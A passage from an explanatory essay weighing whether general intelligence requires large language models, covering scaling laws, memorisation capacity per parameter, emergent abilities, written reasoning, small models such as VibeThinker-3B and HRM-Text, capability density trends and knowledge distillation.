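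- 3 billion parameters: 1.69 + 406.4/(3 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 1.69 + 0.24 = 1.93
- 1 trillion parameters: 1.69 + 406.4/(10¹²)^0.34 ≈ 1.69 + 0.03 = 1.72

The difference of 0.21 means the larger model would typically give the actual next token about 23% more probability. This difference is about three times the gap the formula predicts between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the curve again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The 2022 team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, the minimum losses rise to 2.06 and 1.85, which are still 0.21 apart.

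The correction does make it harder to replace parameters with data, though. Even with unlimited data, a model would need about 11 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's predicted loss under the corrected constants, up from about 3 billion under the original ones.

Neither version is very reliable at a trillion parameters, because the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of data. On one large collection of training runs, this formula cut the error in predicting bigger models to about a third.

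The constants are also specific to one method, and Hoffmann and colleagues hoped later methods would raise the exponents. If α rose from 0.34 to 0.40 and nothing else changed, the smaller model's penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.07.

A higher minimum loss also does not set a limit on any given skill, since the extra 0.21 might come mostly from names, dates and quotations. Singh and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve separately to nine benchmarks (standard tests), measuring how well models of up to 3 billion parameters predicted the right answers. Doubling the parameters cut the size penalty by about 10% on a test of common sense but by 31% on a set of science questions. These fits are rough. When a model size was left out of the fit, predictions for it were off by 5% to 24% on average, depending on the test. Still, the fits suggest that greater size improves different abilities at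 quite different rates.

### Room for facts

Size matters most obviously for facts that a network can't work out for itself, such as the year in which an obscure museum opened.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information language models can store by training them only on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer, which together come to about 48 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must hold, then divided that by its number of parameters. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across many model shapes and sizes when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100 presentations.

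In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens to measure how much the models could memorise. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write down but only 400 with the trained model's help, the model has memorised 600 bits. The team enlarged the dataset until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

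Eight bits make a byte, so these rates convert easily into the capacity of a whole model:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts presented 1,000 times | 2 | 750 MB | 250 GB |
| Facts presented 100 times | 1 | 375 MB | 125 GB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 1,350 MB | 450 GB |

The two main figures differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can produce in answer to a question, while Morris and colleagues count any memorised data. The capacity measurements that Morris and colleagues list also come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying them to 3 billion is a long extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random labels. There is probably no single true value for bits per parameter,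 but within each set-up capacity grows roughly in proportion to size.

Real models seem to behave similarly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On that trend, a trillion-parameter model would score about 40 points more than one with 3 billion.

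On the test of factual knowledge, newer models gained only about 0.1 points a month over older models of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, models of fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Letting a model reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average to the factual score, and nothing on the most obscure questions. So developers have learned to fit more reasoning ability into a given number of parameters, but not more facts.

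The test's design somewhat exaggerates the link with size. While building it, Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. The scoring also treats a refusal as a failure, so cautious models appear to know less than they do. But scores on SimpleQA, a fact test by other researchers, also barely improved over time for a given model size. Only ten models had suitable scores for that comparison.

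How well a model learns a fact also depends on how often the fact appears in the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rose with the count. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions competitively. Retrieving relevant documents when a question is asked takes far fewer resources than scaling models that much.

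All this shows that a small model can't know everything. That counts against small general systems only if general intelligence requires more facts than a small model can hold, which seems unlikely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB. Under good conditions, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold over 40% of that, which is far more than any adult knows.

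Ordinary training wastes much of a model's capacity because it rewards the model for predicting every kind of text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half. At least part of the advantage of size under present methods therefore comes from poor data, which developers can improve.

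Limited capacity may even help models generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then started replacing memorised details with general patterns.

### Skills that appear suddenly

A stronger argument for a minimum size is that some skills seem to be missing from small models altogether. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability. If reasoning were emergent, a network below a certain size might never acquire it.

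However, the jump can come from the scoring, as with the five-digit sums described earlier. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a realistic case. Nineteen models took a test of multi-step problems, and most scored near zero until a sudden rise among those with the most training compute. When the researchers scored each step separately, a trend fitted only to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last. That step was a simple division rather than a test of advanced skill, so mistakes had probably accumulated in the earlier steps. The ranking also did not simply follow parameter count, since a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on three times as many tokens, beat one with 32 billion.

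Scoring does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the exams, the researchers also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. This measure can register small gains that a right-or-wrong score misses, but it also stayed flat until about the same loss.

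More importantly, Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did equally well, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. The threshold is therefore a level of loss, which a developer can reach by adding parameters or data. Similarly, in an older comparison they cite, LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam because its makers trained it on more and better text.

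Such a threshold would still rule out small models if it lay below their minimum loss. But the figure of 2.2 can't be compared with the minimum losses calculated above, because Du and colleagues used different text and split it into tokens differently. Nobody has shown that general intelligence, as opposed to a particular exam, has such a threshold.

Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same size that differed only in their random starting parameters. Some learned a skill and others failed completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a series with one model at each size could show a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces the jumps to moments in training when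 a network learns which earlier tokens matter for a task. Its models had only 14 to 410 million parameters, and the 2025 paper relied on toy models and partly retrained ones, because repeating large training runs is too expensive. If the same holds at larger sizes, a single model's failure is weak evidence that other models of its size can't learn the skill.

### Serial work and written reasoning

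A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations at once, but it needs the output of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do in sequence. This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as tracking the positions of five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds for 64 swaps. Longer lists take more rounds, and a long enough list will need more than the network's layers can perform.

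Making the network wider, with more operations in each layer, is a poor remedy. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) points out that a shallow network may need exponentially many parameters to make up for missing depth. (It relies on the widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions can't be solved much faster in parallel.)

Larger models usually have more layers, but the gain in serial depth is modest. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on the number of successive basic operations that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform before they output a token. The limit was 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, an increase of about 2.6 times for 27 times the parameters.

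Written reasoning allows serial work with much less compute, because each new token can build on the ones before it. With the compute that the 27-billion-parameter model uses for one token, the smaller model can write about 27. Together, those tokens allow up to about 121,000 successive operations, ten times the limit for the larger model's single token. These are upper limits, and a network may actually use far fewer operations.

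Theory supports the idea that small networks gain a great deal from writing out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. The network has to grow only very slowly as the problem gets longer. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

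*Ceiling of a Task* (Fan and Xiao, 2026) proves that transformers need written reasoning for some tasks. If filler replaces the reasoning on a sufficiently serial task, accuracy drops to chance, however the model was trained. Fan and Xiao also trained small transformers on puzzles much like the one with the cups. The networks solved puzzles of every length tested when they wrote out their reasoning, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. On such problems, a small model that writes out its steps beats a much larger one that has to answer at once.

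### Reliability on long tasks

Size has a further advantage that neither stored facts nor serial depth fully explains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without having them write out their reasoning.

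All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, was correct less than half the time after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain several circuits for the same job, whose errors partly cancel out. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

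Results from more varied tasks are mixed. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on exhaustive jobs such as sorting long lists of identifiers. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, larger models did better but still failed most tasks. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters completed 2 of 240, one with 122 billion completed 11, and a DeepSeek model completed 41. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the correlation between reliability per step and the logarithm of parameter count was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation in reliability between models.

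*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, was more reliable on the longest tasks than Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion and completed none of them at the first attempt. Maverick uses only part of its network for each token, so it does less computation than its parameter count implies. The models also had different makers and training, which may well matter more than their size.

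Written reasoning also helped with long tasks. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and found that models then made more new mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were still affected, but Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, models as large as Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A network can in principle add numbers in parallel, so the failures without reasoning don't reflect a hard limit on depth, and Sinha and colleagues think training on the task might change the results. But a trillion parameters did not make up for the lack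 of written reasoning steps.

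## What small language models can do

If an ability needs a large network, nobody should be able to train a small one that has it. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026), from the company that runs the Chinese social network Weibo, describes a model with 3 billion parameters. On several hard tests of competition mathematics and programming, it did about as well as models with more than 600 billion. This is probably the best evidence so far that difficult reasoning doesn't require a large network.

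### Contest problems with 3 billion parameters

The team began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model that Alibaba had already pretrained, and trained it further in four stages:

1. Larger "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the small model learned to imitate the ones that passed checks. A second round used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three times out of four.
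2. The model practised by reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then on programming and then on science. Training gave most weight to problems it solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves.
3. The team collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and trained a single model on them, so that it would keep all three sets of skills.
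4. A last round rewarded the model for following users' instructions, such as limits on format.

The table compares the result with the scores of three leading models of the time. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

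| Test | VibeThinker-3B (3 billion) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

The team also tested the model on 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four attempts at each. Of the 128 attempts, 123 (96.1%) passed every hidden test. The rate was 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 89.8% for Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters.

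Xu and colleagues attribute the 3-billion-parameter model's gap on GPQA Diamond to facts that a small network has no room to store, and they don't claim that it matches large models in general. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't explain the whole pattern in the table, because the model also trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points on OJBench, which tests programming with answers that a computer can check. Size also doesn't fully explain the gap in science, since Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters, scored 76.2 on GPQA Diamond.

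### How far to trust the scores

Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, so its pretraining can't have included contests from 2026. Later training could have included them, though the team removed problems that shared strings of words with the tests. This filter can miss reworded problems, which is a concern because the team made new training problems by rewriting existing ones. Leakage is less of a concern for the LeetCode results, since the last of those contests took place only about two weeks before the report came out.

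The main scores for most of the mathematics tests are averages over 64 separate attempts, and none of the main scores comes from picking the best of many answers. Xu and colleagues report higher scores for a second procedure, in which the model writes 32 solutions, extracts five key claims from each, checks the claims itself and chooses the answer with the most reliable support. This raised the AIME score to 97.1 and the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6, but GPQA Diamond rose only to 72.9. Even without the checking, writing 32 solutions takes about as much inference compute as writing one solution of the same length with a 96-billion-parameter network.

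Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the rival models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, so the test conditions may have differed. A single AIME problem is worth more than 3 points, so the model's narrow lead there is meaningless. The programming results are also hard to reconcile. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, beats VibeThinker-3B by 5 points on LiveCodeBench and 16 on OJBench, yet it passed only 76.6% of its LeetCode attempts. Contest problems seem to be a noisy measure even of programming ability.

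A bigger limitation is that nearly all these tests pose a short, self-contained problem with a known answer. The mathematics tests are marked only on the final answer, whereas judges at a real olympiad mark the proof. The model's makers did not train it to use software tools. In guidance reproduced on Hugging Face's *VibeThinker 3B* page, they advise against using it as an autonomous coding agent and suggest larger models for broad knowledge. So VibeThinker-3B is not generally intelligent under the working definition.

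VibeThinker-3B's results refute the narrower claim, reasonable before June 2026, that scoring above 90% on AIME takes tens of billions of parameters. On IMO-AnswerBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 48.7 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 80.9, a gain of 32 points for about a hundred times the parameters. VibeThinker-3B scored nearly 28 points more than Qwen3.5-4B with fewer parameters. For this skill, better training raised the score almost as much as a hundredfold increase in size. Nobody has published the result of applying the same training to a 397-billion-parameter model, which might do better still.

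### Less training data and less compute

VibeThinker-3B inherited a pretrained network and learned from larger teachers, so it is not evidence that training can take little compute. Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of training, mostly by choosing the text more carefully. In 2023, Microsoft's TinyStories project trained networks with at most about 30 million parameters to write coherent children's stories, using only simple stories written by larger models. Microsoft's phi models, starting with one of 1.3 billion parameters, did the same with textbook-like material and matched much larger models at writing short programs.

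In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch in 46 hours on 16 data-centre chips, for about $1,472. They used 40 billion different tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute.

The method differs from ordinary pretraining in three ways. First, the model trains only on instructions paired with responses, and learns only from its errors on the responses. Second, it can relate every part of an instruction to every other part, including words that come later. Third, the network reuses its parameters. One half updates three times for each update of the other half, and this cycle runs twice before the model outputs a token. This reuse lets the network do more steps in sequence without getting larger, but takes about four times the computation of a single pass.

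On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, HRM-Text scored 84.5%. Qwen3.5 2B scored 53.0% after training on 36 trillion tokens, and Olmo 3 7B scored 75.5% after 6 trillion. The results were closer on MMLU, a broad exam, where HRM-Text scored 60.7%, Qwen3.5 2B 64.5% and Olmo 3 7B 65.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much each change contributed, keeping training compute the same. An ordinary transformer with the usual objective scored 48.4% on GSM8K. Training only on responses and letting the model see the whole instruction at once raised this to 75.1%, and the new network design added another 9 points. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from changes that would work in an ordinary transformer. With those changes, the ordinary transformer did about as well on GSM8K as Olmo 3 7B.

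Much of the advantage probably also comes from training on questions like those in the tests. The largest source in the training collection was a group of datasets that present standard language tasks as instructions. One of them, FLAN, includes the training questions for several of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, such as DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic. HRM-Text scored 82.2% on DROP, while Qwen3.5 2B scored 30.8%. A gap that large seems more likely to come from familiarity with the format than from a better grasp of English.

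The team checked for test questions in the training data. Only DROP showed a significant effect, and only under one of two settings. Even there, the model scored 81.1% on questions with no overlap, barely below its overall score. But this check is meant to catch repeated questions, so it wouldn't detect training on thousands of similar ones.

HRM-Text is strong evidence against the claim that a model needs trillions of tokens to score well on these benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about general ability. The model handles at most 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for long agentic tasks, and none of the tests was open-ended. Wang and colleagues accept that size and data matter more for factual coverage than for reasoning. They have not tried the design above 1 billion parameters, and their compute total excludes running the larger models that wrote some of the training material.

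### Seven million parameters and coloured grids

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

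The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises the draft, and can go through this process up to 16 times (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Like HRM-Text, it replaces parameters with repeated computation.

However, the model can't read or hold a conversation, while a language model that attempts the same puzzles can also write an email or explain a contract. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes how the model is trained from scratch on the competition's own tasks. The figure of 7 million also leaves out the system's task embeddings, which are extra learned numbers associated with particular tasks.

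Like McCarthy's chess example, the result shows only that this one task doesn't require a large system. The puzzles test general intelligence only when the solver was not built for them.

Wang and colleagues tried the same recursive design on text. Their smallest version had 600 million parameters, about 86 times as many as the puzzle solver, and scored 78.5% on GSM8K. A 1-billion-parameter version with fewer repetitions was unstable in training. So the design has some use beyond puzzles, but nobody has shown that a network with this design and only a few million parameters can handle language in general.

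### Ability per parameter over time

These models are part of a trend towards getting more ability out of each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the number the model has. A 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the law came from fitting 29 open models, and density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a twelvefold increase each year.

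Familiar examples suggest slower progress than a doubling every 3.3 months. Li describes a common reading of the law, that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That tenfold reduction in three years means a doubling about every 11 months, while a doubling every 3.3 months would give a reduction of nearly 2,000 times. Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU and that a later Gemma model with a fifty-eighth of the parameters scored about 65%. This large improvement took nearly five years. Neither example is a careful measurement, and the second understates progress because the smaller model did much better, but they give some reason to doubt the faster rate.

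The trend also can't continue forever. If density kept doubling every 3.3 months, then in about nine years a single parameter would match today's 8-billion-parameter models. *Densing Law of LLMs* expects the law to hold for a considerable time, though it acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability and that its figures depend on widely used benchmarks. As developers train more on material that resembles those benchmarks, measured density will rise even if general ability does not.

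The law also fails for obscure facts. If it held, scores on Li's factual questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size, far more than the negligible gain described earlier.

VibeThinker-3B is far ahead of the law's prediction on contest mathematics. It has about 1/224 of DeepSeek V3.2's parameters. At the law's rate, a reduction of that size should take around 26 months, but VibeThinker-3B appeared only about six months after DeepSeek V3.2. It didn't come close to DeepSeek V3.2 on science questions, so concentrated training on contest problems is a more likely explanation than unusually fast improvement in small models generally.

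### Small and large models of the same date

Many favourable comparisons set a new small model against an older large one. In April 2026, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor 15 times its size on every coding benchmark, as The Decoder reports. Results like this show that the size needed for a given level of performance is falling. They don't show that size has stopped helping, because the larger model had older training. Models from one family and date are a better test, and the results that Xu and colleagues collected include two such pairs:

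| Test | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | GPT-OSS, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 73.8 | 94.8 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 48.7 | 80.9 | 61.9 | 75.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 | 83.6 | 61.0 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.2 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 59.2 | 76.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 |

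The larger model scores higher in every comparison. The gaps on AIME are small, partly because all four models are close to full marks, and the gaps on IMO-AnswerBench are several times as wide. The AIME results alone understate how much size matters for mathematics.

The difference also appears outside contests. The 2026 paper *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested models on questions about space and depth in images. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.0 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.0. Written reasoning had raised the larger model's score from 53.4, but Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smallest models, slipped from 56.0 to 53.8. Written reasoning may not help a model that has misunderstood the picture.

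Broader indexes, which combine many tests, give the best available picture of all-round ability. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models on one that includes office work, coding in a terminal and long documents. In late 2026 the leaders in this size range were Nanbeige4.3-33B, with 306 points, and Qwen3.8 27B, with 303. Within the K2 Horizon family, larger models scored higher. The 36-billion-parameter model scored 281 and the 7-billion-parameter model 263, while the 3.7-billion-parameter version scored 242 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich sehr kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (≤4B)*.

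The largest K2 Horizon model uses only 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does roughly as much computation per token as the smallest. Its 39-point lead must therefore come mostly from what the extra parameters store, or from differences in training. Inference compute can have an equally large effect. Qwen3.8 27B scored 262 with reasoning off and 303 at its highest reasoning setting, a gain of 41 points.

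All-round performance is still poor below 4 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion, a score of 15 on its Intelligence Index. That was the highest score of any open model under 4 billion parameters in September, and the next best was 11. Three months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 led the same index with 61.4, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). This gap is far wider than the gaps on AIME. The comparison is approximate because the index may have changed in between, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much.

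### Which size thresholds survive

The claim that general intelligence requires at least 100 billion parameters now looks doubtful. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an Artificial Analysis comparison from April 2026, in which Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B had index scores comparable to GPT-5's. If GPT-5 is generally intelligent by the looser definition of Chen and colleagues, then a model with about 30 billion parameters probably is too. GPT-5 falls well short of the stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, so matching GPT-5 doesn't show whether models this small can meet that standard.

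A model with 27 billion parameters can count as small if each parameter takes up few enough bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts the usual 16-bit version at about 54 GB, too large for a consumer graphics card, and a good 4-bit version at 18 GB, which fits on a card with 24 GB of memory. The company's own version of Qwen3.6 27B uses just over one bit per parameter and takes up 3.9 GB, small enough for a recent iPhone. VibeThinker-3B has a ninth as many parameters but needs more memory, about 6 GB, at 16 bits per parameter. If compression to this degree preserves most of a model's ability, a minimum model size would be more meaningful in bits than in parameters.

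The evidence is still consistent with a threshold of around 4 billion parameters for general ability, at least with present methods. The smaller models that excel do so at contest problems, standard benchmarks or one kind of puzzle, and the best all-round model of that size is far behind the leading models. This doesn't show that 4 billion parameters are too few. VibeThinker-3B reached a level in mathematics that few people would have predicted from its predecessors, and developers have not yet put comparable effort into making a model of that size good at long, open-ended work. One reason is that such work is much harder to check automatically, so developers can't simply reuse the method that succeeded with contest problems.

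## Large models to find a capability, small models to run it

VibeThinker-3B fits on one consumer graphics card, but it started from a pretrained network and learned from larger teacher models. This suggests a compromise on whether general intelligence needs scale. Producing a capability for the first time may take a lot of scale, while using it afterwards may take much less. *Discovery scale* means all the resources used to produce the capability, including any larger models. *Running scale* means the memory and compute needed to use it.

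The compromise works only if small networks can hold the capability and training them without help from a larger model fails or costs too much. The contest results support the first condition, at least for mathematics. The second is harder to establish, and most of the evidence on it comes from distillation experiments.

### What a teacher's probabilities contain

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They compared it to the life of an insect, which has one body for feeding as a larva and a very different one for travelling and reproducing as an adult. A developer can likewise learn with a large network and serve users with a small one. They worked on images and speech, but the same steps apply to predicting text:

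1. The teacher reads a passage and gives every possible next word a score, z.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of word i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all words j. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly.
3. The student reads the same passage and produces its own probabilities at the same temperature.
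4. The training program calculates the student's loss and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. The teacher's parameters stay fixed.
5. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

The student's loss usually has two parts:

loss = w × H + (1 − w) × T² × S

H is the student's ordinary loss on the actual next word, at a temperature of 1. S measures the student's disagreement with the teacher as −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities for word i at temperature T. The weight w sets the balance between H and S, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving H much less weight than S. Raising the temperature weakens the effect of S on the parameters by a factor of about T², so multiplying S by T² restores it.

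Suppose the passage is "She drank her tea from a" and the only possible next words are "cup", "mug" and "shoe". The teacher scores them 6, 3 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 | Target from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 1 |
| mug | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 |

The text shows only that the next word was "cup". The teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "shoe" very odd. A student could learn this from ordinary text, but would need hundreds of similar sentences, because "shoe" appears in only about one in 424 of them.

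Suppose two students both give "cup" a probability of 0.70. Student A gives "mug" 0.25 and "shoe" 0.05, and student B wrongly swaps those two values. Both have an ordinary loss of 0.36, so training on the text alone would treat them as equally good. At a temperature of 3, S is 0.92 for A and 1.00 for B, while a perfect copy of the teacher would score 0.83. B therefore gets a stronger correction. The higher temperature helps because it raises the two wrong words' share of the target from a twentieth to a third.

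In one test, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about them only from how much the teacher thought other digits resembled a 3. (The comparison flatters distillation a little, because the ordinary small network had none of the standard protections against overfitting that the large one had.)

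According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main way to distil reasoning is to train small models on long written solutions from strong reasoning models. This is cruder than training on the teacher's probabilities, because the student sees only one correct word at each step. But the student gets complete worked solutions, which are rare in ordinary text, and its developers need only the teacher's written output.

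### The same network with and without a teacher

The best-known evidence that small models need a teacher comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. One copy learned from a set of 800,000 samples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The other had no teacher and practised by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The scores are percentages:

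| Test | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, more than the 32-billion-parameter model that had learned alone.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A teacher supplies the success directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that small models can represent a good strategy but can't find it by exploring.

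DeepSeek's early experiments seemed to support this. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME under reinforcement learning and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. However, *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics that reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. One of the models that failed was also this size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

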